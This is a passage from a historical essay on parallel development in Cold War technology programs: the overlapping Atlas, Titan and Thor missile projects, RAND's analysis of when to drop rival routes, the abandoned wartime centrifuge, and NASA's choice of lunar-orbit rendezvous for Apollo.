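PERT may still have saved some time in the way Sapolsky describes. A program that has to defend its choices to several offices loses weeks at each one, and its engineers stop work to prepare answers. If the charts kept reviewers away, they could have sped up Polaris even where their estimates were wrong.

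## Atlas, Titan and Thor: overlapping development in the Air Force, 1954–1963

The Air Force paid for two complete intercontinental ballistic missiles, Atlas and Titan, while the Navy paid for alternatives to a few parts of Polaris. Both Air Force missiles had to travel more than 5,000 miles. The Air Force also built a shorter-range missile, Thor, largely from Atlas parts. In 1953 it did not expect to have an intercontinental missile until after 1965, but Atlas entered service in September 1959.

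### A lighter warhead and an easier target

In 1946, the Air Force hired Convair, an aircraft company, to study an intercontinental ballistic missile. It canceled the project a year later because it preferred winged missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. Convair continued the work with leftover funds and its own money until it won a new contract in January 1951. The missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time, according to Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force history. Convair's July 1951 design was 160 feet tall, with five or seven large engines, according to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*.

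By late 1952 weapon designers had found that a small thermonuclear warhead with a very high yield was possible in theory. A smaller rocket could carry such a warhead, which could also land farther from its target and still destroy it. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a one-megaton warhead destroys them nearly four times as far away as a 20-kiloton bomb like the one tested at Trinity.

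According to GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a RAND report in February 1954 recommended accepting a miss of two or three miles and relying on techniques engineers already knew. The report said that with enough money the missile could be operational before 1960, at least five years earlier than planned. Two days later a panel of scientists known as the Teapot Committee gave similar advice. It was chaired by John von Neumann, who had helped promote implosion at Los Alamos. GAO reports that the panel forecast an operational missile in six to eight years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives five to six.

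The Air Force made Atlas its top development priority in May 1954. In July Brigadier General Bernard Schriever opened an office in California to run the program, and by December his engineers had cut the design from five engines to three.

### Overlapping the work and doubling the suppliers

Schriever's method became known as concurrency. Butz's celebratory 1964 article, *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering*, describes how separate teams designed and tested most of a missile's parts at the same time. Each part had to be ready for a test missile on a fixed date, sometimes years ahead. The launch equipment, bases and trained crews had deadlines too. In December 1955, a year and a half before the first Atlas launch, a directive called for 120 missiles at three bases by January 1960.

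Overlapping development meant that a change to one part could force changes to many others. If a fuel pump vibrated more than its designers had promised, engineers might have to alter the engine, the structure and even the warhead.

Schriever also had formal protection from the kind of reviews the Polaris office held off with charts. From November 1955 he answered to one committee in the Air Force and one in the Defense Department, and he could start contractors working before agreeing on final terms with them. Witze writes in *USAF's Missile Program* that normal approval for military construction took at least eighteen months before the money was certain. The missile program could instead put a whole year's construction into one plan.

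Schriever's second device was to hire different companies for the same job. He gave each major part of a missile to a separate contractor and hired an engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to coordinate them. GAO lists the main suppliers:

| Part | Atlas | Titan | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Convair | Martin | Douglas |
| Engines | Rocketdyne | Aerojet-General | Rocketdyne |
| Radio guidance | General Electric, Burroughs | Bell Laboratories, Remington Rand | – |
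| Inertial guidance | American Bosch Arma | AC Spark Plug | AC Spark Plug |
| Nose cone | General Electric | AVCO | General Electric |

Radio guidance uses ground stations to track the missile and correct its course, while inertial guidance uses instruments on board. The Air Force wanted inertial guidance for the final Atlas but expected it to need a lot of research. It kept the radio system so that tests of the other parts could go ahead (Air Force/Space Digest, 1964).

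Many of Titan's suppliers had started as second sources for Atlas parts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force "generally diverted" them to Titan after approving the second missile in 1955. This made Titan quicker to organize, since the companies were already at work, but it made them less useful as a backup for Atlas. A second engine designed for Atlas might have replaced a failed design with little delay, while an engine designed for Titan was of little use unless the Air Force was willing to wait for Titan.

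Atlas also benefited from a failed route, the Navaho supersonic cruise missile, which the Air Force canceled in 1957 after spending about $700 million. North American Aviation, Rocketdyne's parent company, had been developing Navaho, and Butz reports that the engines for Atlas and Thor came directly from Navaho's. The main change was switching the fuel from alcohol to kerosene, which gave about 16% more thrust for the same rate of propellant use.

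### The case for Titan

Atlas had a stainless steel skin so thin that it needed internal gas pressure to hold its shape. The National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs* says some engineers feared the missile would crumple when the engines fired. Titan had a conventional, rigid airframe and two stages, with the second-stage engine starting in flight. Atlas lit all its main engines on the ground and then dropped two of them. RAND had recommended a design closer to Titan, but the Air Force thought Convair's Atlas would be ready sooner.

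In 1956 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, proposed canceling either Atlas or Titan because he considered them redundant. Trevor Gardner, the assistant secretary who had done most to get the program started, resigned that year over cuts to his research budgets. Neufeld writes that Gardner had defended parallel development as insurance against failure and a way to gain time through competition.

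The Air Force later argued for keeping Titan because a second missile would test other solutions to technical problems, bring in more companies and put pressure on Convair. It also argued that two stages were better and that Titan had more room for improvement. If these last two points were right, Titan would be the better missile in the long run and worth building even if Atlas worked.

The Air Force kept both Atlas and Titan but cut the number of missiles. A plan approved in November 1956 removed four Atlas squadrons and called for four squadrons of each type by March 1961. The government lowered Titan's priority in August 1957 but made it equal to Atlas's again after Sputnik. The government also kept both Thor and the Army's Jupiter, which had similar ranges. A committee asked to choose between them failed to agree, and after Sputnik the Secretary of Defense ordered both into production.

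Titan I became operational in April 1962, two and a half years after Atlas, so it did not give the Air Force an operational intercontinental missile any sooner. Its value as insurance can be estimated by supposing that the Atlas airframe had collapsed on its first flight in June 1957 and the Air Force had started Titan only then. Titan took six and a half years to develop, so it would have been ready around the end of 1963. Starting it in 1955 would therefore have saved about 20 months if Atlas had failed. The practical gain would have been smaller, because the Air Force received its first squadron of solid-fuel Minuteman missiles in February 1963 and the Navy had Polaris at sea from late 1960.

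### Learning one flight at a time

A second contractor could supply a replacement engine or guidance system, but the Air Force still had to flight-test each missile design before relying on it. The first Atlas lost thrust and was destroyed after 25 seconds, and the second also failed. The third succeeded in December 1957. These early missiles had only the two booster engines. Later series added the third engine, separation in flight and closed-loop guidance, and an Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958. Early the next year, about six months before the missile was due to enter service, the program lost five in a row.

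The table below splits the development of five Air Force missiles into the periods before and after each missile's first launch attempt. Most of the dates come from Air & Space Forces Magazine. Atlas's start date is when it received top priority, and the other start dates are those of contracts or program approval.

| Missile | Start | First launch attempt | In service | Start to first launch (months) | First launch to service (months) |
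|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | May 1954 | June 1957 | September 1959 | 36 | 27 |
| Thor | December 1955 | January 1957 | June 1959 | 13 | 29 |
| Titan I | October 1955 | February 1959 | April 1962 | 39 | 38 |
| Minuteman | February 1958 | February 1961 | February 1963 | 35 | 25 |
| Titan II | November 1959 | March 1962 | June 1963 | 28 | 15 |

Thor reached the launch pad in about a third of the time Atlas took, mainly because it reused Atlas's engine, guidance and nose cone. It then took slightly longer than Atlas to get from the pad into service. Titan II went from pad to service fastest, presumably because its engineers had already learned from Titan I.

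The time in the last column reflects base construction and crew training as well as flight testing. Titan I's first four launches succeeded, but in December 1960 an elevator valve failed and a missile fell back into its silo. The explosion wrecked the launch test site, and the first successful test of the whole weapon with its ground equipment did not come until September 1961.

### Thor and the missing test stand

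The Comptroller General's 1960 audit makes Thor the best-documented example of production getting ahead of testing. The Air Force refused to give the auditors its internal reviews, so their report covers the faults they could document rather than the program as a whole.

The main fault concerned captive testing, in which engineers bolt a complete missile to a stand and run it through a simulated flight. The Air Force's plan of November 1955 scheduled Thor's first captive firing for May 1957 and its first flight for July. The planners already called this a "maximum risk" program, meaning that they would accept a later date for a reliable missile in return for an early demonstration. Companies competing for the contract then promised even earlier flights. The Air Force's evaluators thought those dates too optimistic, but the service moved the first flight from July 1957 to December 1956.

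The test stand was ten months late, partly because the Air Force and the contractor disagreed over who would pay for $252,530 of fixed equipment. The contractor waited for an agreement before ordering parts that took months to arrive. Avoiding this delay would have cost very little for a program that was soon spending about $2 billion a year.

Thor made its first launch attempt in January 1957 and its first full-length captive test in May 1958. In the 16 months between, the Air Force tried to launch 14 missiles. Four exploded on the stand, safety officers destroyed two, one broke up and three stopped early. Only four completed their powered flight. Two of the explosions each put a launch stand out of use, one for about two months and the other for almost three.

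The Army ground-tested every Jupiter before flying it. Of the eight it launched in the same period, four completed their powered flight and none exploded on the stand. To GAO, the comparison appeared to show the value of full captive testing "conclusively", but the samples were too small to be conclusive. If the two missiles had been equally reliable, Jupiter would still have done at least this much better by chance almost three times in ten.

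The difference in testing was also smaller than it sounds. The Army counted 25 to 30 seconds as a full-length firing, and the Thors had run for 5 to 12.5 seconds on the launch stand, except for one that blew up. The Army already had a suitable test stand from earlier missiles. Still, a ground test can find some faults without destroying the missile, so the Air Force had good reason to want one before a flight.

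The audit's evidence on production is more persuasive. Douglas shipped Thors to Florida faster than crews could launch them, and by December 1958, 11 were waiting. Whenever a flight or ground test revealed a fault, mechanics had to change every missile in the queue. An Air Force survey of eight Thors found an average of 876 jobs on each after it arrived, about three-quarters of them modifications or instrument changes. Preparing a missile took an average of 137 days, compared with an estimate of 60.

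Douglas planned to launch 47 test missiles by the end of June 1958 but launched only 16. The flight program ended in December 1959, a year and a half late. The Army used the results of each Jupiter flight to modify the next missile before it left the factory, and usually launched it within a month of delivery. Producing more Thors gave the Air Force more missiles to repair but did little to help it learn faster.

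### The same pump in three missiles

Atlas, Thor and Jupiter had different airframes, and Jupiter had its own guidance. But all three used Rocketdyne engines with nearly identical turbopumps, the high-speed pumps that feed propellant to the engine. GAO reports that pump failures ended the flights of three Atlases, three Thors and two Jupiters between October 1957 and September 1958.

Rocketdyne noticed in mid-1957 that bearings were moving out of place during ground tests. In early 1958, tests in a vacuum chamber showed that the low air pressure above 90,000 feet made the lubricating oil foam, and the bearings failed. The Army postponed two Jupiter launches, fitted parts to hold the bearings in place and made other changes. It resumed flying in May and had no more pump failures in the flights the auditors reviewed.

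The Air Force put the new parts in engines still on the production line. It did not refit engines it had already received, arguing that the evidence was inconclusive and that a recall would delay testing. In August it lost a Thor carrying the first American moon probe, and in September it lost an Atlas. It sent the remaining pumps or engines back for modification only after these losses. Modifying a complete engine took about a month.

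GAO thought the Air Force could have done this earlier without delaying the launches planned for July or later. But before August there had been ten flights in a row without a pump failure, so the risk the Air Force took was more reasonable at the time than it looks in hindsight. The episode also shows that Thor and Jupiter offered little protection against a fault in the Atlas engine, while Titan offered much more because its engines came from another company.

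### What brought the date forward

The Air Force declared Atlas operational in September 1959, when Strategic Air Command took over one launch complex in California. The first full squadron followed in August 1960. The 1953 plan had set a date of 1965, about six years after the declaration and five years after the first full squadron.

RAND thought that relaxing the requirements would save at least five years, given enough money. In September 1951, before the lighter warhead, the Air Force's research command had estimated that even the giant version of Atlas could be ready by 1960 with "proper application of funds and priorities". RAND attributed the savings to relaxed requirements and the command attributed them to money and priority, but they are nearly the same five years, so they can't be added together. The 1951 estimate was probably optimistic, since it came from officers who wanted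 the missile. The lighter warhead probably mattered most because it made the project believable enough to get priority and money.

RAND's forecast was close to the actual date, although RAND made it before Schriever's office or Titan existed. But RAND expected the bases to be ready within about six months of the end of prototype testing, so it was already assuming considerable overlap. The forecast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Schriever's methods added little.

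Concurrency saved the Air Force roughly an estimated 18 to 26 months at its first Atlas squadron in Wyoming, about as much as overlap had saved on *Nautilus*. The Air Force approved the site in May 1957, two weeks before the first Atlas launch attempt, and the squadron was ready 39 months later. If the service had waited for a full-range flight before choosing the site, and had still needed 39 months, the squadron would have been ready in February 1962. If it had waited for the operational version to fly successfully, the date would have been late 1962. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the builders may have spent part of those 39 months waiting for missile equipment.

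Atlas did less well against the schedules written after the program sped up. In March 1954 Gardner proposed having four missiles by mid-1958, but the first launch complex entered service more than a year after that date. The target of 120 missiles by January 1960 slipped further. The National Park Service's *ICBM Evolutions* puts the number of Atlases at 126 by 1962.

### Early obsolescence

The first missiles were not very reliable. Butz puts the success rate for all types of Air Force intercontinental missile at just over 60% of firings by 1964. At that rate, a planner would have to aim three missiles at a target for a 94% chance that at least one would work, before allowing for damage from an enemy attack. Atlas improved with use. By the last launch of this Atlas family, in 2004, it had succeeded in 477 of 576 attempts, including space launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

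Base designs also kept changing. The first Atlas sites were exposed launchers on the surface, while later ones had some protection against blast and were farther apart. For Titan, planners moved from surface launchers to silos with elevators, then to silos that could launch the missile directly. Each improvement made the earlier bases look more vulnerable. The 1960 audit did not cover base construction, so it gives no figure for the cost of these changes.

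The propellants were another weakness. Atlas and Titan I, like Jupiter, used liquid oxygen, which had to be loaded before launch. This made their reaction time about 15 minutes, while an enemy missile might arrive within 30 minutes. Titan II's propellants could stay in the tanks, which cut the reaction time to about 30 seconds.

The Air Force was slow to adopt these propellants. A Defense Department scientific committee recommended them in January 1958, and Schriever's old office asked for them in March 1959, after further tests. Headquarters approved the change that November, and the planned date for the first squadron moved from October 1962 to March 1963. GAO blamed the five-month delay on the time spent deciding, apparently over the $163 million cost. The Air Force replied that the auditors did not understand how large a decision it was, but offered no other explanation for the new date.

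Atlas left service as a weapon less than three years after the force reached 126 missiles, and Titan I stood on alert for only about three years. The early squadrons gave the country missiles when it had few others, but the later ones are harder to justify. In 1958, supporters of Minuteman wanted to fund it instead of a larger Titan force. The government chose to wait until Minuteman had been shown to work. Its first flight succeeded in February 1961, but by then the Air Force had committed to the Atlas and Titan I bases, and it kept receiving their squadrons into 1962.

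## When to drop a route: the RAND economists and the abandoned centrifuge

While the Air Force was deciding whether to keep Titan alongside Atlas, economists at RAND were studying the general question of how long to keep paying for rival designs. They thought managers knew too little at the start to choose just one.

### Start wide, then cut

In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958), Klein and Meckling advised managers to begin with work that would suit many possible end products and to narrow the choice as results came in. They and a colleague, Mesthene, had studied how new weapons turned out. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) covered many of the postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing and navigation systems.

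The RAND economists first argued that early estimates are unreliable. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, looked at 24 weapon systems begun since the war and found that only three ended up with the engine their designers first chose. Of six fighters, only one kept both its planned equipment and role.

Unreliable estimates alone do not justify pursuing several routes. Klein imagined a project in which nobody learns anything until the whole $100 million is spent. In that case, the manager might as well back the best guess, unless he is willing to pay for a second complete project as insurance. But if spending $15 million or $20 million resolves most of the uncertainty, he can start several projects and drop the weak ones.

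Klein's evidence that early work is cheap came partly from jet engines. Testing a preliminary model cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, while full development could cost more than $150 million. By the time a company had spent a third to a half of the total, it could usually tell whether the engine would be good.

He also collected 35 forecasts of when eight missiles would be ready. To compare early and late forecasts, he divided each error by the time actually remaining, so a five-year error with ten years to go counted the same as a one-year error with two years to go. The forecasts improved fairly steadily in seven of the eight programs. In the eighth, they got worse after development began and did not improve much until late in the program. Early work also cost less per month than later work, so managers had learned more after a given share of the spending than after the same share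 of the time.

Scherer, then at Harvard, objected in a comment printed with Klein's paper that managers learn different things at different speeds. Early tests show whether a device can work, but problems with reliability and running costs often emerge late. He also warned that extra routes spread the best engineers thinly and could give managers more alternatives than they could evaluate. In his judgment, technical problems that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable caused less than 30% of the delays and cost overruns. Klein wanted much more evidence before accepting that. Secrecy kept most of the case studies out of print, so outsiders could not settle the argument.

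### Nelson's model and the rule of three or four

Nelson advised starting several projects and then "cutting down the list of competing projects as estimates improve". Lenfle notes that Nelson recommended this only when scientists know too little to choose with confidence and time is too short to try the alternatives one after another. If there is no great hurry, Nelson thought, more background research should come before any development. Nelson also wanted prototypes to be cheap compared with the whole system.

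The fighter example that he published in 1961 also shows how the value of time changes the best number of routes. Each prototype costs $10 million and has a 60% chance of revealing a poor design, so with *n* prototypes the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ. Finishing a good design costs $50 million, and finishing a poor one costs $50 million more and takes 30 months longer. The averages are therefore

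cost = 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ (in millions of dollars)

time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ (in months)

The last two columns below add a charge for each month the program takes.

| Prototypes | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Total if a month is worth $1 million | Total if a month is worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 | 380.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 342.0 |
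| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 323.2 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 | 315.9 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 | 315.6 |

Nelson used $1 million a month, at which three prototypes are best. At $5 million a month, five are best, though barely better than four. These results fit RAND's rule of three or four routes.

The rule depends on each route having a fair chance of success. When the chance is small, the best number of routes can be far larger. Scherer considered a case like the early search for a drug, in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run at once, the most profitable number is 108, and even then the chance of at least one success is only 66%. In the search that led to nylon, DuPont made 81 compounds and took five further.

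### When the early test can be wrong

In Nelson's example, a flight test always shows whether a design is good. Suppose instead that a test correctly identifies a route as fast or slow only 80% of the time, and that there are three routes, each equally likely to be either. A fast route takes 30 months in all and a slow one takes 54. The first six months, which end with the test, cost $5 million per route. After that, each remaining route costs $4 million a month until one finishes.

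A route that passes the test has an 80% chance of being fast, and one that fails has a 20% chance. At least one of the three routes passes 87.5% of the time. If the manager keeps the route with the best result, choosing at random among ties, the chance that it is fast is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 72.5%.

| Plan | Chance of having a fast route | Average time (months) | Average cost ($ million) |
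|---|---|---|---|
| Start only one | 50% | 42.0 | 149 |
| Start three, keep the best one | 72.5% | 36.6 | 137 |
| Start three, keep the best two | 84% | 33.8 | 238 |
| Start three, keep all three | 87.5% | 33.0 | 339 |

Starting three routes and keeping one is faster and cheaper than starting only one. Keeping a second route after the test saves almost three months and costs another $100 million, while keeping the third costs about the same again and saves less than one month.

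If the test is right only 60% of the time, starting three routes and keeping one takes 40.2 months on average, which is less than two months faster than starting one and costs slightly more. A manager with such a poor test should either improve it before dropping routes or, if time is valuable enough, keep more routes going.

A sensible decision to drop a route can still turn out badly. With the 80% test, a manager who keeps one route will drop a fast route and keep a slow one 15% of the time. So even if a discarded route would have worked, discarding it may not have been a mistake.

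### Why the bomb project cut the centrifuge

The RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean wrote in 1960 that the successful method of making material for the first bomb had originally seemed one of the least promising. Scherer points out that they never named the method. The centrifuge, by contrast, was one of the two favorites in December 1941, along with gaseous diffusion, but eleven months later the project canceled the centrifuge production plant.

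A gas centrifuge is a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 at the center exceeds the ratio at the wall by a factor of

exp(Δ*M* *v*²/2*RT*),

where Δ*M* is the mass difference of 0.003 kilograms per mole, *v* the speed of the wall, *R* the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 300 meters per second and room temperature the factor is about 1.056. That is an increase of 5.6%, against 0.43% at best for one pass through a diffusion barrier. Making the gas circulate up and down the cylinder multiplies the effect, so a longer cylinder separates more.

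The gain rises steeply with speed, but so does the stress on the cylinder. A long, thin cylinder also bends and vibrates violently at certain speeds, and the operator has to accelerate through those speeds without wrecking it. Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia had been building centrifuges since the 1930s. At Columbia, Harold Urey and Karl Cohen estimated that making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would take up to 50,000 machines with one-meter rotors, or 10,000 with four-meter rotors if anyone could build rotors that long.

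Beams's trial machine achieved only about 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and motors, shafts and bearings kept failing at high speed. The early tests showed that the method could separate isotopes but left the reliability problem unsolved, and a plant with thousands of machines would need them to run for months. Scherer described this pattern in his comment on Klein.

### Would it have saved a year?

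Gregory Benford's case for keeping the centrifuge goes back to Edward Teller, for whom he worked at Livermore. Benford told Scientific American that Teller, over lunch, had called dropping it a bad judgment by Groves that cost more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford is certain that another six months would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems, and he thinks a bomb would have been ready in the spring of 1944.

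Teller's claim is thus a secondhand recollection. Benford has a personal connection to the story, because Cohen, who did the centrifuge calculations, was his father-in-law and is the hero of his novel. But Teller and Benford have a point about the alternative, gaseous diffusion, which still lacked a working barrier when the project dropped the centrifuge.

Even if the six months had been enough, the spring 1944 date is hard to believe. With a working machine in May 1943, the project would still have had to make thousands of copies and build a plant. K-25 took 19 months from the start of construction to its first product, and at that pace a centrifuge plant would have started up around December 1944. At a kilogram a day, it would have made enough uranium for a gun bomb two months later, in about February 1945. Los Alamos froze the gun design that same month. The uranium was actually delivered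 in July, so the centrifuge would have saved about five months.

Groves could have saved more time by building the plant while engineers were still fixing the centrifuge, as he did with K-25. That might have brought the uranium forward to the fall of 1944, which would have given Los Alamos good reason to finish the gun sooner. But he would have been ordering tens of thousands of machines without knowing what the working design would be.

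### Too early a cut, or too narrow a design

Engineers did make the centrifuge work after the war. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop one as a captive in the Soviet Union, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia by 1960. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, recommends physicist R. Scott Kemp's article "The End of Manhattan" as the best account of how a nearly abandoned method became a major nuclear proliferation concern.

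Ord, drawing on Kemp's article, says the changes to the centrifuge were fairly minor and all used existing engineering techniques. The rotor pivoted on a needle, and magnetic fields held it up and spun it. A loose bearing and dampers allowed it some movement. Small teams did this work, and the resulting centrifuge was about 50 times as efficient as the other methods of separating uranium.

Ord attributes the wartime failure to the American and Soviet teams settling on a basic design too quickly and then making only small adjustments. If that is right, six more months of repairing the old motors and bearings would probably have achieved little. Some trials of the wartime machine seem to have continued into early 1944 without saving it. The bomb project had compared five ways of making bomb material, but within the centrifuge route it hardly compared different ways of supporting and driving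 the rotor. It was more willing to explore different designs for Hanford's reactors.

Canceling the production plant looks defensible by RAND's reasoning. The project expected each of its five methods to cost about $100 million, the centrifuge's early results were poor, and the engineers could help elsewhere. A little of the money would have been better spent on a small, separate team to start again on the rotor and its supports. Klein's argument supports this, because the test would have been cheap and a good result could have changed the decision.

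It is unclear how much time such a team could have saved. The Soviet work had less urgency than the Manhattan Project but plenty of skilled people, and it took years, not leading to a pilot plant until 1957. The postwar parts were simple, but finding the right combination was evidently harder. Wartime teams in Britain had also given up on centrifuges, which suggests that the solution was not obvious.

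A dropped route also tends to keep the reputation it had when work stopped, since nobody is producing evidence to change it. Kemp writes in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) that the United States led in centrifuge design, abandoned the technology while it was still immature, and then decided it was not a viable alternative, while Europeans remained interested. Thermal diffusion avoided this during the war only because the Navy kept funding it.

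### How parallel trials left the textbooks

In 1969 Abernathy and Rosenbloom showed that managers of real projects could collect the cost and time data needed to choose between parallel and sequential work, and warned that ignoring such data was expensive. Their study was one of the last of its kind for many years. According to Lenfle, the parallel approach disappeared from writing on project management in the late 1960s.

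In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch find it ironic that project management traces its origins to the atomic bomb and the early missiles, since those projects combined trial and error with parallel trials. The profession's standard method begins with a clear goal and a defined system, then proceeds through phases, with a review before each one. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, Lenfle and Loch write that experienced managers who hear the real story in their seminars "react with distaste".

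Pentagon policy is probably part of the explanation. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, moved major weapons decisions into his own office and wanted the services to settle a weapon's design and cost before starting full development. A project manager given a settled design has no rival routes to compare. Lenfle and Loch say project management ended up in an "order taker niche", carrying out moderately new projects that others had defined.

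The phased method suits most of what project managers build. Klein had made the same distinction between a fighter and a bridge. Bridge engineers mostly apply what they already know and can expect their first design to work. The method causes trouble when a manager uses it for a project like a fighter, whose engineers can't expect that.

Researchers later took up parallel trials again when they studied modular products, in which several teams can try different versions of one part. Christoph Loch and others worked out when parallel trials are better than learning from one trial at a time, and reached conclusions close to Nelson's. According to Lenfle, this newer work on uncertain projects did not refer to RAND's.

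## Apollo: rival plans on paper, rival contractors for risky parts, 1961–1969

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. By then NASA, the civilian space agency, had sent one astronaut into space, for fifteen minutes, and had not decided how to reach the Moon. It spent the next year comparing complete plans on paper, then built only one. But for two of the lunar lander's engines, it paid rival companies to build hardware.

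### Three ways to the Moon

In direct ascent, one enormous rocket called Nova would send a spacecraft to the Moon, where the whole craft would land and later take off for home. Earth-orbit rendezvous would use two smaller rockets, one to launch a tanker and the other to launch a crewed ship, which would refuel in orbit and then land on the Moon in one piece. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, just one of these smaller rockets would send a mother ship and a small lander into orbit around the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in the lander, and its upper half would bring them back to the mother ship.

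The smaller rocket was the Saturn C-5, later renamed the Saturn V. The weights below are estimates based on the Apollo 11 rocket's launch weight of roughly 6.4 million pounds, assuming the same ratio of weight to thrust for Nova.

| Plan | Rockets | Thrust at launch (million lb) | Launch weight (million lb) | What lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ascent | One Nova | 12 | About 10 | Whole spacecraft |
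| Earth-orbit rendezvous | Two Saturn C-5s | 15 in total | About 13 in total | Whole spacecraft |
| Lunar-orbit rendezvous | One Saturn C-5 | 7.5 | About 6.4 | Small lander |

Lunar-orbit rendezvous needs less rocket because landing anything on the Moon and bringing it back takes so much fuel. The trip down from lunar orbit and the trip back up each require a change in speed of about 2,000 meters per second. With an exhaust speed of about 3,000 meters per second, each pound that makes the round trip has to start in lunar orbit as

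e^(4,000/3,000) ≈ 3.8 pounds.

The other 2.8 pounds are propellant, and tanks and engines add more weight. Leaving the heat shield and the return fuel in orbit therefore saves weight. In early 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, calculated that this could cut the mission's weight by half or more (Hansen 1995, *Enchanted Rendezvous*).

A separate lander also needs its own cabin, guidance and power supply, which offset part of the saving. But many people at NASA objected mainly because of the danger. If two ships failed to meet in Earth orbit, the crew could still come home, but astronauts who failed to reach the mother ship near the Moon would die there.

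### Houbolt's campaign

John Houbolt, another Langley engineer, began promoting lunar-orbit rendezvous in 1960. He claimed it would reduce the load leaving Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Max Faget, a leading spacecraft designer, told the audience "His figures lie" at a briefing that December.

In 1961 several committees studied the Moon landing, and Houbolt failed to persuade most of them. One planned around the Nova rocket and avoided the question of rendezvous. Another ranked his plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, a distant third behind two forms of Earth-orbit rendezvous. A third committee made him a member but would not let him discuss lunar orbit, because its instructions covered only Earth orbit. In November he bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-ranking official, complaining that the committees' ground rules had determined their conclusions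 in advance.

Faget had a point about the figures. Houbolt's letter proposed doing the job with a single Saturn C-3, a smaller rocket than the C-5, a proposal The Space Review calls unrealistic. In early 1962 NASA's spacecraft center in Houston was aiming for a lander of about 20,000 pounds. Chance Vought, a company that studied the plan for NASA, estimated 30,000 pounds, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history reproduced online by Apollo Explorer. The lander that Apollo 11 took to the Moon weighed about 33,000.

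The estimates were still good enough to rank the plans. Houston estimated that the C-5 would have to send 75,000 pounds toward the Moon, and Chance Vought estimated 85,000. Even the higher figure was more than 40% below the roughly 150,000 pounds that direct ascent needed.

Seamans passed Houbolt's letter to the head of crewed spaceflight, Brainerd Holmes. Holmes asked his new deputy, Joseph Shea, to compare the plans and to get NASA's feuding centers to agree. Shea had their engineers present their favorite plans to one another. The Houston center came to support Houbolt's plan early in 1962, partly because its designers could not find a good way for astronauts to see the ground while landing the whole spacecraft.

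NASA officials disagreed about how much Houbolt mattered. Robert Gilruth, the director of NASA's Houston center, later maintained that the agency would have chosen the plan even without Houbolt. But Seamans remembered Gilruth's people showing only disdain for it in 1961, and George Low, another senior NASA official, credited Houbolt's letter with reviving it.

### Von Braun changes sides

The main holdout was the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was developing the Saturn rockets under Wernher von Braun. On June 7, 1962, his staff presented their work to Shea for six hours and mostly favored Earth-orbit rendezvous. Von Braun then recommended lunar-orbit rendezvous.

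He thought all the plans would work with enough time and money, including a fourth that would send two men directly to the Moon on one C-5. His main argument was about the schedule. The spacecraft's two hardest jobs were landing on the Moon and returning through Earth's atmosphere, and using a separate vehicle for each would let engineers develop both at once without compromising either design. The plan also required less coordination between NASA's centers.

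Von Braun strongly opposed switching to Nova. Its first stage, about 50 feet across, would not fit under the 40-foot rafters of NASA's rocket factory in New Orleans, and his managers estimated that the switch would delay the first orbital launch by 14 to 24 months. He also warned against building Nova alongside the C-5, because NASA would end up with "two grossly underfunded and undermanaged programs". The Air Force could afford both Atlas and Titan, but two Moon programs would have competed for the same money, managers and test sites.

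Von Braun's change of position is more persuasive because his own center, Marshall, stood to lose work. Lunar-orbit rendezvous needed fewer of Marshall's rockets, and Houston would manage the lander. In May, Shea had suggested that Marshall might take on lunar vehicles and other future projects to compensate.

NASA announced on July 11 that it had chosen lunar-orbit rendezvous. Apollo Explorer reports Shea's estimates that this method would cost $9.2 billion, compared with $10.6 billion for either main alternative, and allow a landing six to eight months sooner. NASA also ordered urgent studies of a two-man spacecraft as a backup, if possible one that could fly directly to the Moon, but it did not order any backup hardware.

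### The science advisers object

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and a panel of outside experts preferred the two-man direct flight. They doubted that lunar-orbit rendezvous would save time and thought NASA was underestimating the risk to the crew. In early July Wiesner and his aide Nicholas Golovin had found a table in NASA's own papers that gave lunar-orbit rendezvous a higher chance of disaster than the other plans. Shea replied that the table contained an error and that the chances were about equal.

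Neither side could prove its case with reliability figures, because nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together in orbit and the results depended on what each side assumed about rendezvous. Weight and engineering difficulty were easier to compare. NASA's contractors reported in October that the two-man flight was possible but would be harder to develop and would land later. By then NASA was claiming that any other plan would delay the landing by ten months. The people who made NASA's estimates had already chosen a plan, although some of their critics were not neutral either. One panel member was a paid consultant to North American Aviation, which was building the command module, the crew's main cabin, and wanted it to land on the Moon.

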